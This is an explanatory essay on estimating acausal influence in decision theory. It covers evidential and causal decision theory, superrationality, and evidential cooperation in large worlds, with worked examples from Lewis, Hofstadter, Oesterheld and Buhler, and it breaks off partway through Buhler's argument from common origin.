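# Estimating One's Acausal Influence: How Far a Choice Is Evidence About Distant Choices

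## The question and the quantity to be estimated

Acausal influence is the bearing that one agent's choice has on another's when neither choice causes the other. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players also think alike and know that they do. A player who cooperates can therefore be fairly sure that the other is cooperating too, even though her choice did not cause the other's.

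Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a player deciding what to do should take into account that her choice is evidence about another player's choice. Anyone who thinks she should must then estimate how strong that evidence is when the other player is only somewhat like her.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, described a version of the dilemma in which each of two prisoners may take $1,000 lying in plain view. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Lewis asked what would serve as a replica of a prisoner. His answers range from an atom-for-atom duplicate, through a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus, to "simply another person", the fellow prisoner. Some replicas match the original's decisions more reliably than others, and Lewis thought that even a poor one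 might have some predictive power.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a symmetric universe in which a traveller has an exact double on the other side. The traveller touches what looks like a gigantic mirror and feels his double's hand. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies in the other half of the universe, killed by a stone he never held. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and held that it comes in degrees, so that even a markedly imperfect replica can matter to a choice. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, starts with two artificial agents that have identical source code and moves on to civilizations in causally disconnected parts of a very large universe, some of whose members are probably much like humans.

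The estimate is easy at the near end of this range. Two copies that run the same deterministic program on the same input must make the same choice. The only uncertainty left is logical uncertainty, because an agent that has not finished reasoning does not yet know what the program will output. At the far end, the choices may differ. A human and an alien who both wonder whether to help strangers may share some habits of reasoning but not others, and it is not obvious what either one's choice indicates about the other's.

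### Evidential and causal decision theory

Both main theories rank acts by expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state if she performs the act, then adds up the products. The theories disagree about how to interpret "if she performs the act".

Under **evidential decision theory** (EDT), the agent uses an ordinary conditional probability, P(state | act). She supposes she has performed the act, updates her beliefs as she would on any other news, and judges how good the world then looks. Under **causal decision theory** (CDT), she uses a causal probability, which an act can raise or lower only by helping to bring about or prevent the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence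 that the second will land heads, but it has no effect on the second toss.

CDT and EDT usually agree, because most acts that are evidence of a good result are evidence of it because they help to cause it. Studying, for example, raises a student's probability of passing under both theories. The theories disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The probability that the twin cooperates, conditional on one's own cooperation, is high. The causal probability is the unconditional probability that the twin cooplerates, which is the same whichever act one chooses, because the players are in separate rooms. So CDT recommends defecting against a twin, as it would against anyone else, and EDT recommends cooperating if the evidence is strong enough. The encyclopedia entry favors the causal view and describes cooperation with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious". Lewis also favored the causal view,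 and would defect no matter how alike the partners were.

One player's decision can be evidence about another's even if nothing passes between them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows how, using a diagram that includes each agent's decision rule as well as the decision. A decision is evidence about the rule that produced it, and the rule is evidence about what a twin with the same rule will do.

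EDT requires nothing more than that. Leslie made the stronger claim that the traveller can *ensure* his double's throw, in a sense just as good as causation for getting things done, and that the certainty is not only about what the traveller is entitled to believe. Treutlein notes that functional decision theory and some variants of CDT also recommend cooperation with an identical program, for their own reasons. People have long disagreed about which of these theories is correct, but the estimate can be discussed without settling that. A causal decision theorist can ask how probable it is that a stranger cooperates given that she does, even though she wouldn't base her choice on the answer.

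### The degree of influence

Call the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice can do x or y, and x′ is the act of Bob's that counts as the counterpart of x, his matching act. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, defines Alice's influence on Bob as a difference, for which he writes d:

d = P(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − P(Bob does x′ | Alice does y)

Both probabilities are Alice's own credences. If d is 0, whether she does x or y makes no difference to her credence that Bob does x′. If d is 1, knowing which she does makes her certain whether Bob does x′. The value of d depends on the particular choice and on what the chooser knows, so Alice's d for Bob need not equal Bob's d for Alice. Suppose Alice has already seen good evidence of what Bob chose, but Bob has seen no evidence of what Alice chose. Then Alice's choice can change her opinion about Bob's choice very little,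 while Bob's choice can still change his opinion about Alice's a good deal.

A small game shows what the number does. In Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, where the same quantity goes by the letter c, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and they must choose without seeing what the other does. Under EDT Alice compares two expected values:

- If she pays: $3 × P(Bob pays | Alice pays) − $1
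- If she keeps her dollar: $3 × P(Bob pays | Alice keeps)

The first minus the second is $3 × d − $1, so paying is better whenever d is greater than 1/3. If d is 0.5, paying is better by $0.50.

Bob's general generosity doesn't affect the advantage of paying over keeping. Alice may think that he pays with probability 60% if she pays and 10% if she doesn't, or 95% and 45%. She expects to end up richer in the second case, but the advantage of paying is $0.50 in both. For a causal decision theorist, the two probabilities are always equal, so the first term is zero and paying loses exactly $1.

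When both players face the same terms, the threshold is the cost to the giver divided by the benefit to the receiver. It is very low in Lewis's prison, where the ratio is 1,000 to 1,000,000. Lewis stated the condition differently. He averaged the agent's credence that the other prisoner will match her if she takes the money and her credence that the other will match her if she declines it. Declining has the higher evidential expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The two credences add up to 1 + d, so Lewis's condition is the same as d > r. With his sums of money, the average has to exceed 0.5005, which he called "not a very high standard of reliability".

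Leslie made a similar point with an actor who tries to copy a prisoner's moves and sometimes fails. The prisoner's moves really do cause the actor's, but Leslie offered the case as a parallel to the imperfect replica. With a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand, he thought it could still be sensible to hold out for the million if the actor went wrong 8%, 35% or even 49% of the time. If errors are equally common whichever button the prisoner pushes, those rates correspond to a d of 0.84, 0.30 and 0.02, all above a threshold of 0.001. Only 0.84 would be high enough in the $1-for-$3 game.

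How precisely an agent needs to know d depends on the stakes. Lewis's prisoners need only decide whether they are linked at all. Someone who can triple a dollar for a stranger needs to know whether d is closer to 0.2 or 0.4, which is much harder to determine.

### Why agreement is not influence

How often two agents do the same thing is not enough to determine d, though wording in the literature sometimes suggests that it is. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), for example, gives a condition that is too weak if taken literally: two evidential decision makers could cooperate if they believed "that it was likely that they would be reaching the same decision".

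Suppose that Alice and Bob each defect 95% of the time, independently of one another. Both defect in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both cooperate in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Alice can be confident that they will reach the same decision. But the chance that Bob cooperates is 5% whether or not she does, so her d is zero. If she cooperated in the $1-for-$3 game, where cooperating means paying, she would waste a dollar.

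Alice's d can also be large when she and Bob agree little more often than chance. Suppose Alice still pays only 5% of the time, but Bob is certain to pay if she pays and 50% likely to pay if she doesn't. They now agree in only 52.5% of cases, compared with 50% for two fair coins, but Alice's d is 0.5 and she ought to pay if she follows EDT. The table compares these cases with that of exact copies, with Alice's chance of paying at 5% throughout.

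| | Bob pays, if Alice pays | Bob pays, if Alice keeps | How often they agree | Alice's d | Her gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 0 | −$1.00 |
| Loosely linked agents | 100% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.5 | +$0.50 |
| Exact copies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | +$2.00 |

In the middle row, the same probabilities give a d of about 0.095 from Bob's side, well below 1/3. If he pays, there is roughly a 9.5% chance that Alice has paid, and if he keeps his dollar there is none. Differences in information can make influence lopsided, but this row shows that it can be lopsided without them. This happens because Alice rarely pays, and her paying is strong evidence about Bob's choice, while Bob pays often.

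Lewis's average avoids the mistake because it weights the two conditional probabilities equally, however seldom the agent performs one of the acts. For the independent defectors, the average is (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5, or chance level. Lewis also noted in a footnote that two prisoners who are alike only in being apt to choose at random pose no puzzle, and that defecting is then rational on any theory. Overall agreement is misleading because it mostly reflects what the agents usually do. One of the two probabilities in d is conditional on the act that Alice hardly ever performs, and a high rate of agreement can leave that probability entirely undetermined.

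Exact copies are the one case in which the distinction makes no difference, because d must be 1 if agreement is certain and neither act has probability zero. Intuitions from the twin case therefore carry over badly to near-copies and strangers. "We will probably do the same" and "my choice is evidence about yours" mean nearly the same thing for twins but can mean very different things for everyone else.

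### Similarity and prediction

Finnveden distinguishes two ways agents might cooperate without causal contact. Alice may think that Bob resembles her, so that her cooperating makes it more likely that he, reasoning similarly, cooperates too. Or she may think that Bob will predict her cooperation from what he knows about her and cooperate in response. Both give her a positive d, but the first depends on how Bob's reasoning resembles hers, and the second on what Bob can find out about her and how he treats people he expects to cooperate.

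To isolate influence through similarity alone, Finnveden adopts a "no prediction" assumption. From Alice's perspective, nothing she does is evidence about anything Bob observes, except his own choice in the dilemma and its causal effects. He adds that the only source of correlation is the agents' belief that they may be following similar algorithms. From here on, the quantity to be estimated is the size of this influence.

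The classic case of the other kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one, and a reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box. Lewis's paper argues that this is the same problem as the prisoner's dilemma. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch what it does. The agent's problem is the same whether or not anyone watches, because it is enough that the replica's decision would warrant a prediction. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis against him.

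Lewis showed that the agent's decision has the same structure under both kinds of influence, so once she has an estimate, the arithmetic is the same. One can accept this and still distinguish the two, because the estimate has to come from different evidence. A predictor may have a track record. Leslie's narrator has faced his predictor twenty thousand times and has never seen him get it wrong, which is excellent evidence even for someone who doesn't know how he does it. A fellow prisoner who has never heard of Alice and makes no predictions has no such record, so she must rely on what she knows about how they both think.

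### Where the number matters, and where it is missing

The number matters most in **evidential cooperation in large worlds** (ECL), the proposal that agents in a very large universe should benefit one another's values because doing so is evidence that others do likewise. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced the proposal, building on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, and for some years it was called multiverse-wide superrationality. In Treutlein's account, the universe probably contains vast numbers of civilizations that can never exchange a signal. Some of their members resemble humans closely enough for human choices to be evidence about theirs, and they may want different things. If they also care about what happens outside their own region, and if pursuing any one goal in a single region has diminishing returns, everyone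 could gain by pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals. No one can negotiate or enforce such an arrangement, which makes it a very large prisoner's dilemma. Treutlein calls the idea a crucial consideration for altruists, though the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL notes that it is not currently one of that organization's research priorities. The proposal depends on d. If human choices are no evidence about the choices of agents with other values, then serving those values for this reason is a loss, like paying the dollar to an independent stranger. If they are some evidence, the case for ECL depends on how much, and with very many agents involved it depends mainly on how influence over agents with other values compares with influence over those who share one's own.

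EDT takes the conditional probabilities as inputs and does not supply them. Probability theory defines P(Bob pays | Alice pays) as the probability that both pay divided by the probability that Alice pays, but almost any assignment of the joint probabilities is coherent, so the definition does not settle the value. Two people who both follow EDT could therefore play the $1-for-$3 game with the same distant stranger and choose differently. One has a d of 0.9 and pays, while the other has a d of 0.01 and keeps her dollar. Neither has broken any rule of EDT, and the theory gives them no way to settle their disagreement about d.

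Worked examples avoid this problem by assuming the numbers. Finnveden assumes the 50 percentage points in his game, and the 10 and 20 points in a larger example with makers of paperclips and staples. In Treutlein's model, each player's beliefs about the others can sensibly include the chance that they are similar enough to cooperate, but those beliefs still need a source. Finnveden warns that his results would probably fail for priors with "unjustified correlations in them". This presupposes a standard for when a correlation is justified, and EDT provides none beyond coherence.

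*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests observing similar agents facing the same decision, recording what they saw, what they did and how they fared, and estimating the conditional probabilities from that record. This is good advice for a program that has run many times against its own copies, but no one can compile such a record for a civilization from which no signal will ever arrive. Even when the other agents can be observed, an agent must first decide which of them are similar enough to count, and that is a large part of what she wanted to find out.

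## Similar reasoning as the ground for influence

An agent with no record to consult may still know something about how the other agent thinks. If both work on the same problem in the same way, she can expect them to reach the same answer, just as two people adding the same column of figures should get the same total. On this view, d follows from how similarly the two agents reason, and it can be large even if they have never met.

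### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a magazine column of June 1983 about a game he had proposed to twenty friends. Each friend sends in C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that letter counts as her move in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators get $3 apiece and two defectors get $1 apiece. If the moves differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone therefore gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, while a lone defector would collect $95. Most of the friends defected, and Hofstadter thought they had made a mistake. His argument runs as follows:

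1. Every player decides by reasoning alone, and every player knows this about the others.
2. A valid argument compels everyone who follows it, so if reasoning settles the question at all, it settles it the same way for everyone.
3. Therefore either all the players will send C or all of them will send D.
4. A player gets $57 in the first case and $19 in the second.
5. A player who wants as much money as possible should therefore send C.

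Hofstadter compared the game to dividing 507 by 13. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire who hasn't finished the sum may not know whether the answer is 39 or 49, but she can be sure that a schoolboy in California will write the same answer she does. No signal has to pass between them. If she writes 49 and then corrects it to 39, she also changes her mind about what is on the boy's paper, though his paper doesn't change. Hofstadter thought players should regard each other's letters in the same way, even if the letters are already in sealed envelopes on the table in front of them.

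The first three steps of the argument are about the estimate, and the last two are about what to do with it. If the first three hold, the probability that another player cooperates is 1 given that I cooperate and 0 given that I don't, so d is 1.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. A long division problem has one correct answer and an undisputed method for finding it, but evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what reason requires in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician specializing in logic, called the game a paradox with no rational solution and concluded that he should defect because he would do better that way. Hofstadter protested that Wolf couldn't both deny that logic had an answer and claim that logic forced him to defect. That seems a fair reply to Wolf, but it doesn't show that two careful players, each with an argument she considers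 valid, will settle on the same argument.

Hofstadter also required each player to be rational, to count on the others to be rational, to count on their counting on everyone else, and so on without end. He called reasoners in this relation superrational. Wolf invented a variant that shows how this mutual reliance can break down. Twenty people can each push a button for a sure $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who notices that she is wavering slightly infers that the others are wavering too, since her state of mind is good evidence about theirs here as well. Their doubt gives her a better reason to push, and she infers that they have also noticed this. If each of the other nineteen has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, the $100 is the better bet.

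Hofstadter makes a less demanding argument in the same column. He says television networks can project a national election from a few early returns because voters everywhere feel much the same emotional and intellectual pressures, though each weighs them somewhat differently. A player who is typical in this sense can treat her own choice as evidence of how others will choose, just as the networks use early returns.

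Suppose Alice has no idea what share of people in her position cooperate, so she considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. She treats herself and Bob as two draws from this population. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 2/3 chance that Bob cooperates if she does and a 1/3 chance if she doesn't. Her d is therefore 1/3, without any assumption that Bob follows her reasoning. The figure depends heavily on her ignorance. If she had watched a hundred other people choose, the same calculation would give a d of 1/103.

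### The fellow prisoner as a predictor

Lewis made a case for influence that doesn't assume the players reason well. If the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, as he argued, then the fellow prisoner takes the predictor's place, and the similarity between the prisoners can replace the prediction. A person who would leave the thousand because she trusts a good predictor can't dismiss her fellow prisoner just because he isn't predicting anything. Both cases depend on how confident she is that the prediction, or the other prisoner's decision, will match her choice.

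He added in a footnote that partners may be alike because they are irrational in the same ways. The argument then no longer needs Hofstadter's second step. For example, two children who both forget to carry will make the same mistake in a long sum, so each child's wrong answer is evidence of the other's. Alice can therefore expect Bob to do as she does without knowing what reason requires, or whether it requires anything.

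Lewis accepted all of this but would still have defected. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he wrote that people who take one box are convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Hofstadter's conclusion has the same form: if reasoning leads me to cooperate, it will lead everyone to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can believe such conditionals and still deny that they are reasons to act. So using similarity to estimate how far one choice is evidence about another doesn't depend on evidential decision theory.

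### What makes decisions correlated

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends superrationality from thought experiments about near-copies to agents scattered across a very large universe. Oesterheld begins with a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. For a player who follows EDT and has the same d for each of the other nineteen, giving is better if 19 × $2 × d exceeds $5, or d is greater than about 0.13.

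In one form of the game, the organizer tells the players that they are all rational. Hofstadter's argument needs this assumption, though his letter told his friends only that they were all very bright. In the other form, the organizer tells the players that they think in similar ways about strange decision problems. Oesterheld mostly argues from this second form, because he considers it more rigorous and because there is usually no authority to assure agents that they are all rational. It includes perfectly rational players as a special case, in which their choices are perfectly correlated.

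He then considers near-copies that differ in small ways. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third receives the letter in a different typeface. None of these differences is likely to affect what they decide. The correlation weakens as differences accumulate, but it stays strong as long as they don't affect how the agents reason.

Oesterheld's most useful point about the source of the correlation is that if someone does something only because of reason X, her doing it gives her no evidence about what people who don't know or care about X will do. For example, when Anna bandages her injured right arm to stop the bleeding, she doesn't learn that people in general are likely to bandage things. He applies the rule to superrationality as well. If the other nineteen players make fun of superrationality whenever they can, a player who gives for superrational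 reasons has no grounds for expecting them to give.

The rule also limits what agents can gain by tailoring their policies to themselves. A player named Dennis might like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But Dana doesn't share his reasons for favoring Dennis, so acting on them gives him no evidence about whether she will favor him, though it may be evidence that she is making an exception for herself.

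Even if Oesterheld received such a letter, he wouldn't think his choice settled the others' choices with near certainty, and he thinks the conditions for superrationality usually fail on Earth. He finds it difficult to state general principles for how the decisions of different agents in different situations correlate. He suspects there is no simple answer beyond what would follow from a solution to decision theory and to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent that is itself part of the world should form beliefs about it. Neither problem has an agreed solution. He expects the answer to depend on one's prior beliefs, though he thinks it probably makes sense to speak of a correct one. Without those solutions, he relies on intuition, which he considers fairly good because people infer one person's behavior from another's every day.

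### A mixture model

A small model makes it easier to see what the argument from similarity has to supply. Suppose Alice thinks that, with probability q, Bob is running the same procedure as she is on the question at hand, so that he will do whatever she does. Otherwise he decides independently and cooperates with probability b. Then:

- P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) = q + (1 − q)b
- P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects) = (1 − q)b

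Subtracting the second line from the first gives d = q. Bob's general tendency to cooperate cancels, and Alice's degree of influence is her credence that he shares her procedure. In one of Oesterheld's examples, each agent is 80% likely to do the same as the other, whatever that is, which corresponds to q = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the receiver gains more than 5/3 of what the giver loses.

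In a game with Hofstadter's payoffs, b matters to the decision even though it doesn't affect d. A defector gains $2 by defecting against a cooperator but only $1 by defecting against another defector, so defection is more tempting when others are likely to cooperate. Cooperation is better if q is greater than (1 + b)/(3 + b). This threshold rises from 1/3, if everyone who doesn't share Alice's procedure defects, to 1/2, if they all cooperate. Hofstadter's argument could therefore hold even with considerable doubt about step 2, since Alice's credence that the others reason as she does needs only to exceed a threshold between a third and a half.

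The model assumes that q is the same whichever act Alice chooses, but it may not be. Suppose she thinks that most people defect because they follow a familiar argument, and that the few who cooperate do so for various unusual reasons. If she defects, she may put the chance that Bob shares her procedure at 30%. If she cooperates, she may put it at only 2%, because she has evidently reasoned in some uncommon way. With b at 5%, the probability that Bob cooperates is 6.9% if she cooperates and 3.5% if she defects, so d is about 0.03. If she had estimated q from how often people reason as she usually does, she would have put d at 0.3.

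Hofstadter sets q to 1 by assuming that the players are perfectly rational, and Lewis lets it depend on the prisoner's own confidence in the resemblance. Under Oesterheld's rule about reasons, only agents who could be moved by Alice's reasons belong in q, but the rule doesn't specify how many of them there are. She can't get the number by counting shared traits either, because two people might have the same upbringing, language and job and still differ on the decisive point.

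To justify a high q, Alice needs a procedure that is specific enough to determine the choice and common enough that Bob is likely to run it too. Nearly everyone runs the procedure "do what seems best on reflection", but two people can run it and do opposite things, so sharing it doesn't justify the first line of the model. "Apply EDT, treat the other player as a near-copy and cooperate if the benefits are large enough" comes much closer to determining the choice, but very few people run it. Exact copies satisfy both conditions trivially. It is an open question whether any procedure satisfies them for a stranger, and most of the disagreement about acausal influence is about this question.

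### Agents who want different things

Evidential cooperation in large worlds requires that Bob can reason as Alice does while wanting something different. Influence over Alice's near-copies is not enough, because they mostly share her values and would pursue them anyway.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of the proposal on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, explains why this might be so with an example in which two agents each decide whether to press a button. It makes no difference that one button is red and the other blue if neither agent cares about the color. It also shouldn't matter that one agent will receive apples and the other money, if each wants the reward equally. But it does matter if pressing the button helps one agent and harms the other. The size of the stakes may matter too, since an agent with a lot to gain may think harder. The two agents have to face problems with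 the same structure and reason about them in the same way.

Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering is left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who value happiness, art or science. Far away, another agent who cares most about art and interesting things lives in a world already full of both, where she could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Each could do much more for the other's goal than for her own. If they reason alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence of the second's.

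To show that such pairs should exist, he argues that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He imagines twenty sadists playing the donation game, with hours of torture as the prize. If their choices correlate strongly enough, each should cooperate, because that gets each of them more torture. The decision theory works as well for them as for anyone else. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who think non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, have significantly different values.

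This shows that a way of deciding can go together with almost any goal, but not how often it does, and q depends on that frequency. Two writers from the same planet and much the same intellectual circle are weak evidence about minds in general. Oesterheld concedes that values and ways of deciding may well be correlated across the universe, but he thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make superrationality much less relevant.

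CLR is more cautious, saying that sympathy for superrationality is only a small part of how a person reasons and that it may be extremely rare for two humans to be similar enough that they should cooperate on this ground. Its summary relies on the size of the universe to supply agents who are similar enough, "whatever these criteria may boil down to in detail". CLR admits that it is very hard to tell which aspects of reasoning count. It also says that once two agents share enough of the relevant similarities, treating their decisions as independent becomes logically contradictory. That is true of two runs of the same program, but for agents who are merely very similar, it is a claim about probability, and one still has to find that probability.

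### Many agents, each weakly linked

Even if q can't be large for strangers, it may not need to be, because there might be so many of them. Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all on the question of superrational cooperation. Suppose that a billion agents remain, and that our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point. We should then expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate than if we don't. In general, for N agents with the same d, the expected number of additional cooperators is N × d.

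Oesterheld argues that this usually isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominates a decision, because the large number consists of many nearly independent chances. Suppose each of the billion agents has a 1% chance of sharing Alice's procedure, independently of the rest. The number who share it is then almost certain to be between about 9.99 and 10.01 million. If instead there is a 1% chance that all of them share it and a 99% chance that none do, the expected number is still ten million, but Alice will most likely influence nobody. Her uncertainty is probably of both kinds. She may be unsure how common her way of reasoning is, which would give her many separate chances. She may also be unsure whether similarity of this sort links decisions at all, and if she is wrong about that, she is wrong about all billion agents at once.

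The sum could also be small or negative if her cooperation made it less likely that some agents cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this is implausible as a general pattern. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the agents who have considered the matter cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does. They would normally raise their estimate a little, but a negative correlation would require them to lower it.

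Mathematics also limits how negatively correlated the choices in a large group can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so the members of a large group can't all oppose one another. Oesterheld shows that, among n agents who each cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), though it can be as high as 1/4. If Alice can't tell the agents apart, her values of d for all the others add up to at least −1 and at most n − 1. Her cooperating could therefore lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but could raise it by as much as n − 1. Oesterheld cautions that the weight of this argument depends on how one distributes credence over the possible covariances.

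Whether Alice should cooperate also depends on how much each cooperator is worth to her and what she gives up to get them. In the donation game, having more players helps a great deal. With 1,000 other players instead of 19, the d that justifies giving up $5 falls from about 0.13 to 0.0025, because every gift now goes to a thousand people and a single player can hand out $2,000 at a cost of $5. Suppose instead that each cooperator pays $1 and one other player, picked at random, receives $3. Alice influences N × d players in expectation, but each of their gifts has only a 1/N chance of going to her. She therefore expects an extra $3 × d from them, and the threshold is 1/3 again, however many players there are. The number of agents also cancels out of Oesterheld's own worked example.

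ECL is meant for agents who care about what happens everywhere, so it differs from both games. If Bob helps Alice's values, that counts in full for everyone who holds them, so the benefits of cooperation do grow with N. The losses also grow, because Alice has influence over agents who share her values, and if she cooperates, more of them will also serve someone else's values instead of their own.

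Suppose that a million other agents share Alice's values and a million share a different set. Each agent can either add 1 unit to their own side's values or cooperate by adding 3 units to the other side's. If Alice's d is 0.01 for each agent on the other side, her cooperating indicates 10,000 more cooperators there, which gains her values 30,000 units. If her d is 0.02 for each agent on her own side, it also indicates that 20,000 of them give up a unit. Including her own unit, the loss is 20,001, so cooperating is better. But if she is more like the agents on her own side, with a d of 0.5 for each, the loss is 500,001 and cooperating is a bad mistake. With ten times as many agents on each side, the gains and losses would both be about ten times as large, so both conclusions would stay the same. Finnveden later turned this comparison into a general formula.

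A large number of agents can therefore make up for a small d, but not for d being much smaller for agents with other values than for agents who share one's own. The second problem doesn't arise in Oesterheld's worked example because it assumes that all agents' choices are perfectly correlated. Elsewhere in the paper, he asks whether superrational agents would form clusters according to how strongly they correlate. He thinks this question is especially relevant if the strongest correlations are among agents with the same values, and he leaves it to further research.

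## Influence confined to near-copies

Many people who would cooperate with a near-copy of themselves see no practical use for the idea because they think such dilemmas seldom or never come up in real life. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, reply that noncausal effects may matter a great deal if the world is large enough. A very large universe probably contains near-copies. But near-copies mostly want the same things, so an agent who influences only them has no reason to serve anyone else's values. She can accept EDT and a huge universe and still have no reason to change what she does.

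Jim Buhler developed this position in two pieces. In *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), he asked how similar two players must be, and in what way, before one should cooperate because of that similarity. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in June 2023, he fully accepts ECL in theory but argues that it gives humans no good reason to change which problems they work on. When he later posted the essay, he warned that it states his views more strongly than he held them and that his thinking had since changed.

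### Three conditions for a link

Two agents are "decision-entangled", in Buhler's term, if one agent's decision is evidence that the other makes the matching one. Buhler lists three things that Alice must find likely before she can believe that she and Bob are linked in this way:

1. They have compatible decision theories.
2. Their ways of forming beliefs are themselves linked. Given similar information, they would reach similar conclusions about whether their decisions are linked, and neither can change their way of thinking unilaterally.
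3. They have seen compatible evidence.

"Compatible" mostly means similar, though Buhler admits that what counts is somewhat arbitrary. Two theories that look very different may be compatible if both allow superrational cooperation. Evidential and causal decision theory are not compatible. If an evidential and a causal decision theorist are told that their choices are linked, the first cooperates and the second defects anyway, so the claim was false. Two causal decision theorists can be linked. If one plays against an exact copy of himself, the copy does whatever he does, although he ignores this when he decides. If he plays against a different causal decision theorist, both will also defect, but Buhler calls that a coincidence.

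A shared decision theory isn't enough, as Buhler shows with two players, John and Arif, who both follow EDT. John believes that they are linked, while Arif thinks that a link requires more than a shared theory and that the other requirements aren't met, so only John has a reason to cooperate. In his later essay, Buhler complains that Oesterheld often seems to assume that compatible decision theories are sufficient.

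A commenter on the 2022 post objected that only the players' beliefs matter, however they came by them. Suppose Alice and Bob have completely different ways of thinking and evidence, but happen to end up with the same beliefs, including the belief that they share both their beliefs and their decision procedure. If that procedure is EDT, both should cooperate. Buhler replied with the example of CooperateBot, a player that always cooperates. Alice may believe that she is linked to it, and given that belief she should cooperate. But CooperateBot would have cooperated even if she had defected, so her belief is false and she gets less than she could have.

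This reply changes the case, because CooperateBot doesn't share Alice's decision procedure. If she and Bob apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, it must give the same result for both. Buhler's point is stronger if Alice might still change her mind about the link. Bob reached his beliefs by another route, so if she begins to doubt the link and defects, he has no particular reason to begin doubting it too. How the two formed their beliefs therefore affects d to the extent that Alice's choice still depends on what she will come to believe. The commenter also granted that, in practice, agents will typically need similar ways of thinking and similar evidence to reach the right beliefs.

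### From all-or-nothing to degrees

Buhler assumes for simplicity that two agents are either linked on a given decision or not. His companion *Appendix* lets Alice be unsure whether she and Bob are linked. It uses the mixture model of the previous section, with q as her credence that they are, so her d equals q. Buhler notes that being partly confident in a complete link is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one.

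Buhler works through a game in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator nothing. Alice should cooperate if her credence that her choice and Bob's are linked is above 1/3, however likely Bob is to cooperate if they aren't. If a lone defector gets 5, as in Hofstadter's game, that likelihood does matter. Buhler shows, with help from Treutlein, that it doesn't matter whenever a player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on her own act and another that depends on the other player's. The threshold is then the ratio of cost to benefit, as in the $1-for-$3 game.

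Since all three conditions must hold, Alice multiplies the probability of each, given the ones before it. For the product to exceed 1/3, each probability must be about 69% if they are equal, which is hard to justify for a stranger. In Lewis's prison, where the threshold is 0.001, three probabilities just over 10% are enough. So even when Buhler's conditions are hard to meet, influence can still matter if the stakes are lopsided enough.

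d can probably also be above zero without all three conditions. When Alice treated herself and Bob as two draws from a population she knew nothing about, she got a d of 1/3 without assuming that Bob had any opinion about links between decisions. Lewis's partners could be alike in their irrationality. Buhler's conditions describe one route to influence, in which two people reason about the link and reach the same conclusion. This may be the route that matters for ECL, because few agents will try to benefit distant strangers' values unless they have thought about why they should.

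### The argument from common origin

In Buhler's essay, Alice is a young woman who wants to devote her career to reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. She learns about ECL and wonders whether to pursue a compromise between her own values and those of the agents linked to her. It would help if she could assume that those agents are a fair sample of all superrational agents. She could then reason about what such agents tend to want in general, as Oesterheld does. Buhler argues that she can't assume this:

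1. If two agents' decisions are linked, this is most likely because they share an origin, such as genes, experiences or a kind of architecture. It is much less likely that they started out differently and converged.
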